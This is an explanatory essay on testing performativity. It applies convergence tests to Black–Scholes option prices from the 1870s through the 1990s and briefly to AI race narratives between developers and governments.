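# Convergence tests of performativity: from option prices to AI races

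## What a convergence test is and what it can show

Performativity is the effect that using a theory or model has on the thing it describes. Sociologists of finance developed the idea largely around one case, in which the prices of options in Chicago moved towards the values of a formula after traders began to use it. An option is a contract that gives the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. A convergence test looks for performativity by comparing the gap between a model's predictions and observed behaviour before and after the model spreads. When people act on a model and then behave as it predicts, the test tries to establish whether the model was already right or became right because they acted on it. Good predictions alone can't settle this.

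Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that a forecast can influence an outcome and still predict it accurately. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell their argument in *Performative Prediction*, which is about machine learning. Suppose a forecaster publishes a prediction p between 0 and 1, and the outcome R(p), also between 0 and 1, depends on that prediction. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere, because R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1. At that point the prediction equals the outcome it causes. Suppose, for example, that R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. A forecast of 0.6 then produces an outcome of 0.6. A forecast of 0.2 produces 0.4, so it influences the outcome but is still wrong. Someone who saw only the forecast of 0.6 and the outcome of 0.6 could not tell whether the forecast had any influence. Later machine learning research has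 turned this existence proof into a method. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains how to find predictors that shape social outcomes and also predict them accurately.

The two cases differ in what would have happened without the belief. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, uses the example of a teacher who believes that a student is gifted, gives the student harder material and sees good results. The belief created the results if the student would have done badly under a teacher with low expectations, and only reflected existing ability if the student would have done well anyway. Teacher and student usually assume that the belief reflected ability, and they are often right, which makes it harder to notice when the belief created the results.

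### MacKenzie's four categories

Most of the vocabulary comes from *An Engine, Not a Camera* by the sociologist MacKenzie (2006), where generic performativity means any use of a piece of economics by people outside academia, such as traders, regulators and policy makers. Such use need not change anything. MacKenzie mentions the US radio spectrum auctions, which drew on game theory, as a possible case of theory as an "empty gloss" on a process that would have come out much the same without it. *Questioning the performativity thesis* (2009) also argues that the auctions did not make auction theory true, and that they are not a convincing example of any weaker form of performativity.

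Effective performativity requires that using a theory make a difference. Financial economists had argued that professional managers systematically failed to beat the market, and this led firms to launch index funds, which hold the shares in a market index, from the early 1970s. Investors had not had such a product before.

A convergence test is meant to detect the remaining two categories, which are both special cases of effective performativity. In Barnesian performativity, which MacKenzie named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using a model makes the world more like the model. In an example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. In counterperformativity, using a model makes the world less like the model. For example, a traffic service predicts that a road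 will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

A test has to specify the model first, because the choice of model can determine which of these labels fits. The efficient-market hypothesis holds that share prices already incorporate all relevant information. Early tests found anomalies, including higher returns from small firms than from large ones. Investors who believed this finding bought shares in small firms, and, as Biggs recounts, the anomaly disappeared. This was Barnesian performativity for the efficient-market hypothesis, but counterperformativity for the claim that small firms give higher returns.

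*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a false belief that leads people to behave in ways that make it come true. In its example, a sound bank fails in 1932 because a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. MacKenzie preferred new terms to Merton's, partly because he wanted to mark the strong effects as special cases of something broader, the building of economics into the machinery of markets. "Prophecy" also suggests that the effects depend on people's beliefs, but a model built into software or a routine can have effects even when the people running it doubt it or have never heard of it.

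MacKenzie also objects to the word "false" because he did not want to imply that any formula would have come true if enough authoritative people had adopted it. He argues that if an algebra mistake had led the inventors of the option formula to publish values twice as high, traders who relied on them would have lost money systematically and given others openings for arbitrage, which is trading that exploits price discrepancies for riskless or low-risk profit. The wrong formula would therefore not have lasted. As with the invented forecast of 0.2, a formula can influence the outcome without matching it.

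The sociologist Kieran Healy, in an essay on MacKenzie's book, cites an older criticism by Daya Krishna: a bank that stays open also depends on its depositors' belief that it is sound, so the mechanism works with true beliefs as well as false ones. Biggs keeps the older term but loosens "false" to "false or arbitrary". He also treats MacKenzie's category, Barnesian performativity, as the same thing. This is not quite right, because Biggs's definition requires at least some of the people involved to misread the causal order, and MacKenzie's does not. MacKenzie's category is more useful for AI, because a developer could see that talk of a race feeds the race and still race.

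### The test in general form

MacKenzie proposes comparing market conditions and prices before and after a model is widely adopted. More generally, the tester derives a prediction from a model, measures the distance (the gap between the prediction and what observers find) before and after the model spreads, and compares the two measurements. To tell before from after, the tester also needs to know each actor's exposure (the degree to which it knows and uses the model, and since when).

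Merton had already run a rough version of this test. White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Merton argued that exclusion had left those workers with little work except strikebreaking. As evidence, he noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had since admitted Black workers. This supports his argument, but those industries may also have differed in other ways, such as how much work was available.

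MacKenzie calls a move towards the model "evidence consistent with Barnesian performativity", but says it "does not prove performativity", because other causes could have produced the same change. He does not expect certainty, but thinks the question is worth pursuing, as historians pursue other questions of cause.

The raw comparison can be badly misleading. In a hypothetical case, a model predicts that firms will spend 10 per cent of their budgets on safety. They spend 16 per cent before the model spreads and 12 per cent after it, so the distance from the prediction falls from 6 points to 2. If a recession alone would have cut the share to 13 per cent, the recession accounts for 3 points of the 4-point fall and the model for 1. If the recession alone would have cut it to 11 per cent, the model has kept the share a point further from the prediction than it would otherwise have been. The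 model's effect is then counterperformative, even though the test shows convergence.

The change in distance equals the model's effect plus the change that would have happened without the model, and a before-and-after comparison measures only the sum. A comparison group of actors with similar incentives but less exposure to the model gives an estimate of the change that would have happened anyway. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner similarly split a predictive model's error into its error on the world before deployment and the change in that error when deployment alters the world. A platform can therefore predict well by learning what people want or by steering them towards what it predicted.

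It is hard to establish how far a model is from the data, because a model yields predictions only together with assumptions about the situation, and a poor fit may be the fault of the assumptions. Economists who tested the efficient-market hypothesis needed a standard for what counted as an excessive return, and in the early years they usually took it from another theory, the Capital Asset Pricing Model. When an anomaly appeared, they could not tell whether the hypothesis or the pricing model had failed. Theory can also affect the data. MacKenzie describes how the University of Chicago team that compiled the standard record of US share prices looked for typing errors. They knew that one month's price change barely helps to predict the next month's, so they treated any large jump followed by a similar jump back as a probable mistake. This was sensible, but it slightly biased the record toward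 theories in which price changes are independent.

### Four possible findings

If behaviour moves closer to the model, Barnesian performativity is one of several possible explanations. Actors may have found the best course by trial and error, and the model may simply describe it well. MacKenzie raises this objection to his own case, noting that traders may have slowly learned the right way to price options. Healy's version is harder to dismiss. He holds that the option formula was a discovery about how the market's rules worked, and that traders changed the market by using it because it was useful to them. On this view, discovery and performativity are parts of the same process, so it makes little sense to treat them as competing explanations. Outside conditions can also change until the model's assumptions hold. *Constructing a market, performing theory*, an earlier study of the Chicago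 options exchange, credits both such changes and the use of the theory in arbitrage. How far the theory contributed to those changes has to be studied separately. Finally, people may adopt a model because behaviour has already started to match it.

Behaviour that moves further from the model suggests counterperformativity, but a shock could also have broken the pattern whether or not anyone used the model. Actors may also have stopped using the model, in which case the distance grows because a Barnesian effect has worn off. That is close to the opposite of counterperformativity, but the measurements look identical.

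People are most tempted to read too much into a finding of no change. Perhaps nobody used the model, or people used it only for show, as critics of the spectrum auctions suspect. But the model may also have had a real effect that some other influence cancelled out. And if the distance between the model and the world was close to zero from the start, using the model could hardly have reduced it. In that case, a flat result cannot count against performativity.

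Option prices followed the last pattern, moving closer to the model's predictions until the crash of October 1987 and further away after it. This pattern is more informative than convergence alone because it counts against the idea that actors were gradually learning the right answer. People do not usually unlearn a right answer all at once. A defender of the learning account can reply that the crash changed the right answer. The reversal also does not show whether use of the model helped create the conditions in which it failed or whether the failure had an outside cause.

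### Terms from options and from races

A call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a set price, called the strike price, on or before a given date. A put option gives the right to sell. Volatility is how much the asset's price fluctuates, and higher volatility makes an option worth more. The Black–Scholes model is the 1973 formula that prices an option from the asset's price, the strike price, the time remaining, the interest rate and the volatility. (The economist Robert C. Merton, who shares the credit for it, is not the Merton of the self-fulfilling prophecy.) Nobody can observe volatility directly, so analysts often use the formula in reverse to find the volatility that makes the Black–Scholes price equal the market price. This is the implied volatility. A volatility skew is a systematic difference in implied volatility between options on the same asset with different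 strike prices, and under the model there should be no such difference.

A race model is a formal model in which rivals compete to develop a technology first. Each rival can move faster by cutting back on safety, but doing so increases the danger.

In the simplest versions, each side picks one of two options. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for example, paired participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A reaction function is a rule that sets one actor's choice based on a rival's, such as "choose Unsafe if the rival did so last time". An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. If each of two developers does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, both cutting corners is an equilibrium, even if both would prefer that neither did.

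### Why run the test on AI

One of Merton's examples was an arms build-up. Two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it on. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) fear a similar dynamic between the United States and China. They find it far from clear that China is racing towards superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy, argues that the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) had already assessed the risks of the race narrative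 as well as those of an actual race.

These warnings describe a mechanism but don't measure it. They also apply more to some actors than to others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage saying that the story of a US–China race began as a fiction, and that the actual race is mostly among US-based companies. If that is right, belief in a race could contribute a good deal to competition between governments but rather little to competition between firms that were competing anyway.

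In practice, it matters whether changing the belief would change the behaviour. Merton thought that such a circle breaks only when people abandon the belief that started it, and he doubted that educational campaigns could persuade them to. Biggs asks whether, in Merton's main example of racial discrimination in schooling, white Americans withheld education because they believed Black Americans to be less able, or whether that belief was a rationalisation for hatred and fear. The same doubt applies to AI. If talk of a race mostly justifies what companies and ministries would do anyway, then talking them out of it would not change their behaviour, and a convergence test with a good comparison group should show that the model's own contribution is close to zero.

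## The model case: testing option prices against Black–Scholes

The Black–Scholes model suits a convergence test because it gives an exact price, which researchers can compare with the price traders paid. Economists made such comparisons with data from the 1960s to the 1990s to find out whether the formula was accurate and whether the options market was efficient. Sociologists later used the results as a before-and-after comparison. The methods changed over time, so the results are harder to interpret than they first appear.

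### The formula

For a call option on a share that pays no dividends, where the holder can exercise the option only on its expiry date, the formula is:

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

C is the price of the call, S the share price, K the strike price, T the time to expiry in years, r the annual interest rate on riskless lending and σ (sigma) the annual volatility of the share. N(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, and multiplying by e^(−rT) converts an amount of money at expiry into its value today.

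The second half of the formula is the expected cost of exercising the option, which is the strike price in today's money times the probability N(d₂) that exercise will be worthwhile. The first half is today's value of what the holder expects to receive in return. Both are calculated as if the share price grew on average at the riskless rate. N(d₁), which traders call the option's delta, is the number of shares that the seller of one call must hold to cancel out a small move in the share price.

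For example, a share trades at $100 and a three-month call on it has a strike price of $100. With an interest rate of 5 per cent and a volatility of 30 per cent, d₁ is 0.158 and d₂ is 0.008, so N(d₁) is 0.563 and N(d₂) is 0.503. The present value of the strike price is $98.76. The call is therefore worth $56.29 − $49.71 = $6.58, and its seller should hold 0.563 of a share.

The Black–Scholes formula treats a share as if it earned only riskless interest, even though people buy shares in the hope of earning more, because an option's risk can be hedged. As MacKenzie explains in *Is Economics Performative?*, Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton showed that a trader could combine an option with a continuously adjusted holding of shares and cash so that gains on one side exactly offset losses on the other. This position carries no risk, so it must earn the riskless rate. If it earned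 more or less, arbitrageurs could make money without risk until prices adjusted. The share's expected return is therefore not in the formula, and two traders who disagree about whether the share will rise can still agree on the price of the call if they agree on the share's volatility.

The argument needs strong assumptions. The share price must follow a log-normal random walk with fixed volatility, so changes in its logarithm follow the bell curve and it never jumps. Traders must be able to buy and sell at any time without paying costs or moving the price, to borrow and lend at the same constant rate, and to sell borrowed shares without a penalty. In *An Equation and its Worlds*, MacKenzie (2003) calls the assumptions about market conditions "wildly unrealistic" for 1973. Commissions were high, US rules stopped investors from buying shares entirely on credit, and those who lent shares to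 short sellers kept some or all of the interest on the proceeds.

### Why the test compares options with each other

Four of the five inputs are easy to look up. The fifth is the share's volatility until the option expires, and past price changes are only a guide to it. The price sheets that Black sold to traders listed option values for three volatility estimates per share. So the model gives a different theoretical price for each volatility assumed.

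This makes the price of a single option a very weak test. If the call in the example trades at $7.50, it looks 14 per cent too expensive to someone who assumes a volatility of 30 per cent. But the formula gives $7.50 at a volatility of just under 35 per cent, which is the option's implied volatility. Because the formula's price always rises with volatility, almost any market price will match the formula at some volatility.

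The same problem affects the best-known anecdote about early prices in Chicago. Mathew Gladstein, who worked for a securities firm that had hired Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical values, told MacKenzie that calls were "maybe 30–40 percent overvalued" on the exchange's opening day. In the example, a price 35 per cent above $6.58 corresponds to a volatility of about 42 per cent. If every call on the share had implied 42 per cent, the gap could have come from a disagreement about volatility rather than a fault in the formula.

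Comparing two options on the same share can reveal a failure of the model that a single option can't. Volatility is a property of the share, so if the model is right, all options on one share with the same expiry date must have the same implied volatility. A graph of implied volatility against strike price should therefore be a flat line. Rubinstein (1994), in *Implied Binomial Trees*, calls this a "minimal prediction" of the formula, and it became the key test of the model.

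Suppose a second call on the share in the example has a strike price of $110. At the volatility implied by the first call, the formula gives it a value of $3.69. If the second call trades at that price, the pair passes the test. If it trades at $2.84, its implied volatility is 30 per cent, and no single volatility fits both prices.

Rubinstein measured the size of such a failure with a statistic he called the minimax error. For each possible volatility, he calculated the formula's error on both options and recorded the larger one. The minimax error is the smallest value this larger error can take, which always occurs where the two errors are equal. For the calls at $7.50 and $2.84, the errors are equal at a volatility of about 32.4 per cent, where the formula misprices each call by about 44 cents. If errors are instead measured as a percentage of each option's market price, the minimax error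 is nearly 9 per cent, so whatever the true volatility, the formula misprices at least one of the two options by at least that much.

Passing the test gives the model only limited support. If all traders expected a stable share to have a volatility of 60 per cent, the line of implied volatility across strike prices would be perfectly flat but far too high. The test also doesn't cover changes over time. Rubinstein cites work by David Shimko on options on the S&P 100, an index of 100 large US companies, from 1987 to 1989. Implied volatility tended strongly to rise when the index fell, whereas the model implies no correlation. Rubinstein still considered the comparison across strike prices the most basic test, apart from general arbitrage checks, because it was the easiest to verify. He distrusted comparisons of implied with past volatility because nobody knows the true process that generated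 past prices.

### New York and the first months in Chicago

Before 1973, Americans traded share options in a small, informal market in New York. Researchers could usually get brokers' quotations, but not the prices at which options had traded. One of Scholes's students gained access to a broker's diaries for 1966 to 1969, which recorded all the option contracts the broker had written for his customers. Black and Scholes used the diaries for a test they published in 1972, a year before the formula appeared in print.

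MacKenzie reports that Black and Scholes found only an approximate fit between their formula and option prices. Sellers generally obtained favourable prices, and the mispricing varied systematically with the variance of the share's returns. This variation is hard to interpret, because poor volatility estimates could produce it even if the formula were correct. A share that has just been unusually volatile will on average be less volatile afterwards, so an option value based on its past volatility will tend to be too high. Black and Scholes also noted that trading costs were too high for anyone to profit from the discrepancies.

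The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973. Dan Galai, another of Scholes's students, studied closing prices from its first seven months, about 16,000 daily observations on 201 options, and published the results in 1977. Cox and Rubinstein (1985) describe his method in *Options Markets*. Each day he compared an option's closing price with its formula value. On paper, he bought the option if its price was below that value and sold short enough shares to offset the risk. If the price was above it, he sold the option and bought shares. He adjusted the position daily and averaged the gains. If the market had priced options by the formula, these hedged positions should have earned only riskless interest.

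Galai's simulated trades earned an average of $10 per contract per day, or 10 cents per share. Of the 201 options, 188 showed a gain, but only 71 of the gains were statistically significant. Correcting the formula for dividends raised the average to $15, so the profits did not come from ignoring dividends. A trading cost of 1 per cent, however, eliminated almost all of them. Only the exchange's own market makers, professionals who stand ready to buy and sell, would still have had opportunities, because they paid much less to trade. Galai then repeated the test with a one-day delay between observing a price and trading on it. The average gain fell to $5, and 164 options still showed a gain, but only 12 of those gains were significant.

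Galai's trading profits are a poor measure of how far prices were from the formula, because they also depend on how fast the gap closes. They are also very sensitive to bad data. If someone records Tuesday's price too low and Wednesday's correctly, a paper trader who buys on Tuesday makes a profit that no real trader could have made. Many such errors could explain the drop from $10 to $5, but so could real bargains that disappeared overnight.

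There were good reasons to doubt the data. Cox and Rubinstein point out that an option and its share often last traded at different times, so their closing prices were not properly comparable. Analysts also could not tell whether the option had traded at the dealer's buying price or selling price, a difference that is often a large fraction of the option's price. Galai, in *Empirical tests of boundary conditions for CBOE options*, checked closing prices against theoretical limits and found evidence that the share and options markets were not well synchronised. Cox and Rubinstein add that Galai's main study had jointly tested the formula, the estimates of its inputs and the efficiency of the market. They judged the evidence available at the time inconclusive.

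Three later studies came closer to the equal-volatility test. Each took a weighted average of the implied volatilities of all the options on a share, then looked for options whose prices differed from the values calculated with that average. Robert Trippi used weekly prices from August 1974 to March 1975 and traded on gaps of 15 per cent. Donald Chiras and Steven Manaster used monthly prices from June 1973 to April 1975 and a threshold of 10 per cent. Both studies found abnormal profits.

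James MacBeth and Larry Merville looked for a pattern in the formula's errors, using daily closing prices from 1976 for options on six shares. They found that calls with strike prices below the share price were overpriced relative to the formula, and that calls with strike prices above it were underpriced. This is a downward-sloping volatility skew, the same shape that index options took on after 1987. Cox and Rubinstein suspected that it was an artefact of a small sample and a short period, and they may have been right. But Mixon (2009) finds a skew even in nineteenth-century option prices, so the skew may not have been new in 1987.

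### The exchange's own records, 1976–78

Better data became available when the Chicago exchange released its transaction records, which began in August 1976. They listed the time, price and number of contracts for each trade, the share price at that moment, and every change in the quoted buying and selling prices. Rubinstein's 1985 study used two years of these records, covering options on 30 shares.

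He discarded records that he considered misleading, left out trades near the open and close, and compared matched pairs of options. These choices were reasonable given the problems with closing prices, but they mean that his result describes the part of the trading day when prices were most likely to agree with each other. Traders may have faced larger discrepancies at the open.

For options that differed only in strike price, the typical minimax error was about 2 per cent, or 10 cents on an option worth $5. MacKenzie notes that some errors were much larger. For example, short-dated calls with strike prices above the share price were significantly more expensive relative to other calls than the formula implied. Looking back in 1994, Rubinstein wrote that the biases were statistically significant but that he had found no evidence of economic significance. Another formula would have worked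 better for long periods and worse at other times. He considered Black–Scholes "a good working guide", though not accurate enough for professional market makers.

MacKenzie concludes that by the second half of the 1970s the discrepancies in Chicago had diminished "to the point of economic insignificance". That fairly describes where prices ended up, at least for most traders. How far they had moved is much less certain, because Galai's $10 a day and Rubinstein's 2 per cent are not directly comparable. Galai had to supply a volatility for each share, and any mistake in it counted as an error in the formula. Rubinstein used whichever volatility made the formula fit best, so the formula would have looked better under his method even if prices had not changed.

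Trading had also grown. *The Chicago Board Options Exchange and Market Efficiency* (Finnerty, 1978) reports 34,599 contracts traded in May 1973, the first full month, and 1.5 million a month in 1976. More frequent trading makes it easier to match an option price with a share price from the same moment, so part of the apparent improvement may come from better-matched prices. Researchers can't settle this with the detailed records, because they start more than three years after the exchange opened.

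### Index options before and after October 1987

Rubinstein later applied the same statistic to options on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. He chose this market because it came closest to the model's assumptions, so the formula had its best chance of working there. Holders could exercise the options only at expiry, and traders could hedge them easily with index futures, contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date. He also expected an index to jump less often than a single share.

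He used prices from April 1986 to August 1992 for calls with roughly four to seven months left to run. On each trading day he paired a call whose strike price was about 9 per cent below the index with one about 9 per cent above it, and he reported the median error for each year. The median error was 0.7 per cent in 1986, 1.6 per cent in 1987 and 7.0 per cent in 1988, and it then rose every year to 15.3 per cent in 1992.

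The implied volatilities show the change more directly. In 1986 they fell only slightly as the strike price rose, from about 18½ per cent at the low strike prices to 17 per cent at the high ones. In 1992 they fell steeply, from about 19 per cent to 12½ per cent.

On 19 October 1987 the index fell by about 20 per cent, and MacKenzie records that futures on it fell by 29 per cent. Anyone who already owned put options with low strike prices made very large profits, because the index fell and because implied volatilities typically tripled or quadrupled that week. Afterwards, traders paid much more for these puts as protection against another crash. Rubinstein's sample contains only calls, but arbitrage ties the price of a call to that of a put with the same strike price and expiry date, so when puts with low strike prices become expensive, so do the corresponding calls. Rubinstein called the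 new attitude "crash-o-phobia", though he offered the link to the crash as a tempting hypothesis and did not test it.

His figures do not date the break precisely. The figure for 1987 is the median of daily readings from the whole year, and about four-fifths of that year's trading days came before the crash. The line may have begun to tilt before October, but annual medians can't confirm it. In dollars, the error rose from about 4 cents per $100 of the index in 1986 to 55 cents in 1988 and 91 cents in 1990, then slipped to 86 cents in 1992. As a percentage of the option's price, it kept growing, because calls with high strike prices had become cheap and the same number of cents was a larger share of their price. In both units, the errors after the crash were many times larger than in 1986.

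Jackwerth and Rubinstein (1996), in *Recovering Probability Distributions from Option Prices*, used option prices from the same market to infer a probability distribution for the future level of the index. Options with different strike prices pay off over different ranges of the index, so together their prices imply how much weight the market gives to each possible level. Many distributions can fit the same prices, and one of their methods picks the smoothest. Under Black–Scholes the distribution should be log-normal. They found that since the crash, option prices had implied a probability roughly 10 times the log-normal one for a fall of three standard deviations (about 36 per cent in a year), and about 100 times for a fall of four (about 46 per cent).

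These are risk-neutral probabilities, calculated as if investors were indifferent to risk. They therefore combine what investors expected with what they would pay to avoid a disaster, and are not forecasts. The real distribution was not log-normal either. MacKenzie cites Jackwerth and Rubinstein's calculation that, under log-normality, the fall in index futures on 19 October had a probability of 10^−160.

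Other work found the same shape in different data. *Post-'87 Crash Fears in S&P 500 Futures Options* reports strongly negative skewness in the distributions implied by options on index futures from 1988 to 1993. *The Volatility Smile and Its Implied Tree* plots implied volatility for 47-day index options on 31 January 1994, more than six years after the crash, and it again falls as the strike price rises.

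The skew could also mean that the formula was right and the market wrong. In that case, anyone who sold index options with low strike prices and bought those with high ones between 1988 and 1992 should have made considerable profits. Rubinstein did not check this, because he thought it implausible that traders had left such large profits unclaimed. The question matters less for a convergence test than for finance, because the gap between market prices and the formula's prices grew either way.

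### Shares before, an index after

The good fit of 1976–78 was measured on options on individual shares, while the loss of fit after 1987 was measured on index options. MacKenzie joins the two series by saying that the fit "improved further" when index options arrived, with errors of around 1 per cent instead of 2. But that drop is not evidence that traders moved closer to the model, because the model's assumptions suited the index better from the start. An index averages out the sudden news that makes a single share jump, and index futures made hedging cheaper.

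The switch also leaves the index series with no prices from before traders knew the formula. Index options began trading in 1983, ten years after Black and Scholes published it. The index data can therefore show that the fit was lost, but not that it improved as the formula spread.

Options on single shares may not have changed in the same way as index options after 1987. Rubinstein had only what he called "rough anecdotal evidence" that the problem had spread to other assets, such as the number of conferences about it. An index can develop a skew for a reason that doesn't apply to single shares. Most shares fall together in a crash, so a steep fall in the index is more likely than it would be if companies' fortunes were independent. Traders who learned this in October 1987 could have raised the price of protection on the index much more than on any one company. A fair comparison would require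 applying Rubinstein's method to the same 30 shares after the crash.

The comparison of 1986 with later years is much stronger because Rubinstein used the same index, statistic, and ranges of strike prices and expiry dates throughout. In the table below, only the discrepancies he reports for 1986, 1988 and 1992 are on a common scale.

| Period | Market | Size of discrepancy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
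| 1966–69 | Share options, New York | Approximate fit, with prices that favoured sellers | Black and Scholes, in MacKenzie |
| First seven months from April 1973 | Share options, Chicago | Paper gains of $10 per contract per day, or $5 with a one-day delay | Galai, in Cox and Rubinstein |
| August 1976 – August 1978 | Options on 30 shares, Chicago | Minimax error of about 2% | Rubinstein |
| 1986 | S&P 500 index options | Minimax error of 0.7% | Rubinstein |
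| 1988 | S&P 500 index options | Minimax error of 7.0% | Rubinstein |
| 1992 | S&P 500 index options | Minimax error of 15.3% | Rubinstein |
| After October 1987 | S&P 500 index options | Three-standard-deviation fall about 10 times likelier than under log-normality | Jackwerth and Rubinstein |

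## Judging whether use of the formula caused the fit and its loss

Option prices in Chicago fitted the Black–Scholes formula closely by 1976–78, and prices of index options moved far from it after October 1987. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argue that the theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, and because traders who used it in arbitrage pulled prices towards it. They reject the explanation that it discovered a pattern prices already followed. The main rival account attributes the fit mostly to the exchange itself. The two explanations are hard to separate because the exchange opened in the same spring that the formula appeared in print.

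### From price sheets to prices

Black's sheets gave traders the formula's values for each share's options at different strike prices and expiry dates, so nobody had to calculate anything on the trading floor. Healy notes that other traders sometimes mocked those who used the sheets for not being man enough to work without them. But the sheets made it easy to see which of two options on the same share was expensive relative to the other. Selling the expensive one and buying the cheap one was called spreading.

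In the earlier example, the call with a strike price of $100 implied a volatility of just under 35 per cent, and the one with a strike price of $110 implied 30 per cent. A spreader sells the first and buys the second. Their deltas are roughly 0.56 and 0.33, so he buys 17 of the second for every 10 he sells of the first, which makes his gains and losses from small moves in the share price cancel out. If both prices quickly settle at values that imply 30 per cent, he gains 92 cents on each of the 10 calls he sold, or about $9. If they settle at just under 35 per cent, he gains 85 cents on each of the 17 he bought, or about $14. He doesn't need to know the share's true volatility, only that the two prices will come to imply the same one.

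His own orders help bring them into line, because selling the first call lowers its price and buying the second raises its price. This flattens the line of implied volatility across strike prices, and Rubinstein tested for a flat line. MacKenzie therefore suggests that spreading may have directly reduced the discrepancies that the best tests of the model measured. This is his strongest argument for Barnesian performativity. It doesn't require traders to believe in the model's assumptions or become more selfish, and Healy points out that their motives don't change at all.

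Spreading has much less effect on the general level of option prices. If every option on a share implies a volatility ten points too high, the line is still flat and the spreader sees nothing to trade. To profit from that error, a trader has to sell options, hold shares against them and keep adjusting the holding, and he loses money if the share turns out to be as volatile as the options implied. So the formula could have flattened the line without changing the level much.

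MacKenzie and Millo also argue that economics gave options back the legitimacy they had lost in the first half of the twentieth century. The stigma went back to at least the nineteenth century. *Option markets and implied volatility* (Mixon, 2009) describes how Illinois made it illegal to write options on shares in 1874, and how the New York Stock Exchange banned offers to trade them in 1885, with a penalty of $25. Traders moved to the smoking room just off the exchange floor. The formula made an option look less like a bet by giving it a calculable value, and it helped that Black and Scholes had published their method for anyone to check.

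The dates limit how much the formula could have contributed to the exchange's existence, though. *Creation of a market network* follows the US securities regulator from 1968 to 1973, as its goals changed and it built close ties with people in the market. Over that time, the proposed exchange went from threatening those goals to serving them. Black and Scholes's paper came out in the May–June 1973 issue of its journal, after the exchange had opened in April. Economists who favoured options in general may have helped to win approval, but the published formula came too late for that. The legitimacy it gave the market must have helped mostly with later growth.

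The last part of the account concerns the formula's assumptions. During the 1970s and 1980s, fixed brokerage commissions ended, investors could borrow more easily to buy shares, and computers and communications became much faster. These changes made it cheaper to hold and adjust the hedged position on which the formula rests. Healy counts most of them as ordinary institution-building and politics, and he seems right, since many opponents of fixed commissions had no interest in options. But cheaper trading moves prices towards a formula only if somebody trades on the gaps between the two, and traders can afford to do that only when trading is cheap. The formula and the new conditions probably reinforced each other, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

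### What option prices were like in the 1870s

Mixon, who worked at the bank Société Générale, looked for the effect of modern theory by comparing option prices from long before 1973 with recent ones. A New York financial weekly printed the older prices, which were brokers' quotations for options on 17 shares, mostly in railways, between January 1873 and June 1875. The modern sample covers the 20 shares with the most active options on the Chicago exchange from 2001 to 2004.

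Unlike modern options, the old contracts had a fixed price, and brokers varied the strike price. A one-month option on 100 shares always cost $100 plus a $6.25 commission. A call quoted at 1⅛ had a strike price $1.125 above the current share price. Mixon calculated implied volatility from these terms and compared it with realised volatility, which is how much the share price actually fluctuated.

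He found that traders a century before Black–Scholes behaved much like modern ones. They charged more for options on more volatile shares. Differences in average realised volatility explained 88 per cent of the variation in average implied volatility across shares in the 1870s, compared with 94 per cent in the modern sample. In both periods implied volatility usually exceeded realised volatility, and it tended to rise when a share fell. A sociologist who looked only at the modern data might have credited some of these habits to the formula.

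The level of prices had changed a great deal. The two sets of shares were not equally risky, so Mixon estimated what traders in each period would have charged for the same share. In his fitted equation for the 1870s, the implied volatility of a share with a volatility of 30 per cent is

30% × e^(0.223 + 0.357β)

where β (beta) measures how strongly the share's mark-up over realised volatility moves with the average mark-up. With β at 1, this gives 54 per cent. The modern equation has 0.134 and 0.047 in place of the two numbers in the exponent, and gives 36 per cent. Mark-ups moved together less in the 1870s, so he also tried a β of 0.5 for that period, which gives 45 per cent.

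| | 1873–75 | 2001–04 |
|---|---|---|
| Average implied volatility | 49.7% | 43.1% |
| Average realised volatility | 24.7% | 37.8% |
| Fitted implied volatility for a share with 30% volatility | 54%, or 45% with a β of 0.5 | 36% |
| Average share of weekly changes in a share's implied volatility that market-wide changes explain | 19.3% | 42.8% |

A one-month call with a strike price of $100 on a $100 share would cost about $6.20 at an implied volatility of 54 per cent and $4.10 at 36 per cent, ignoring interest. At the share's actual volatility of 30 per cent, it would be worth about $3.50.

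Modern prices also responded faster to events. In the 1870s, the best guide to a week's implied volatility was the previous week's, which had a weight of more than 0.9 in Mixon's regressions. Recent movements in the share price had a weight of about 0.05. In the modern sample, the previous week's figure had a weight of about 0.5 to 0.7, and recent movements had a weight of 0.2 to 0.3.

None of this separates the formula's effect from the exchange's, since both arrived between the two samples. To examine the timing, Mixon tracked implied and realised volatility from 1971 to 1990 for McDonald's, one of the 16 shares on which the exchange first listed options. Implied volatility exceeded realised volatility by an average of 16.2 percentage points before the exchange opened and 1.2 points afterwards, a statistically significant drop (t = −4.6). He saw no comparable break before the opening, when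 the formula was already circulating among academics and some firms, or when Texas Instruments advertised a calculator that could work out Black–Scholes values. The gap may have narrowed again when regulators halved the deposit that market makers had to put down to buy shares, but McDonald's share price stabilised at about the same time after falling by more than 40 per cent.

Mixon concludes that the exchange was the main cause of the shift in price levels, and that the models played a "key supporting role" in trading activity. In the nineteenth century, a few wealthy men such as Russell Sage sold options through brokers, while small speculators could only buy. He argues that a modern exchange lets far more people sell, so sellers compete and demand less compensation for the risk that volatility will jump. In his equations, the number representing this compensation fell from 0.357 to 0.047,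 which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

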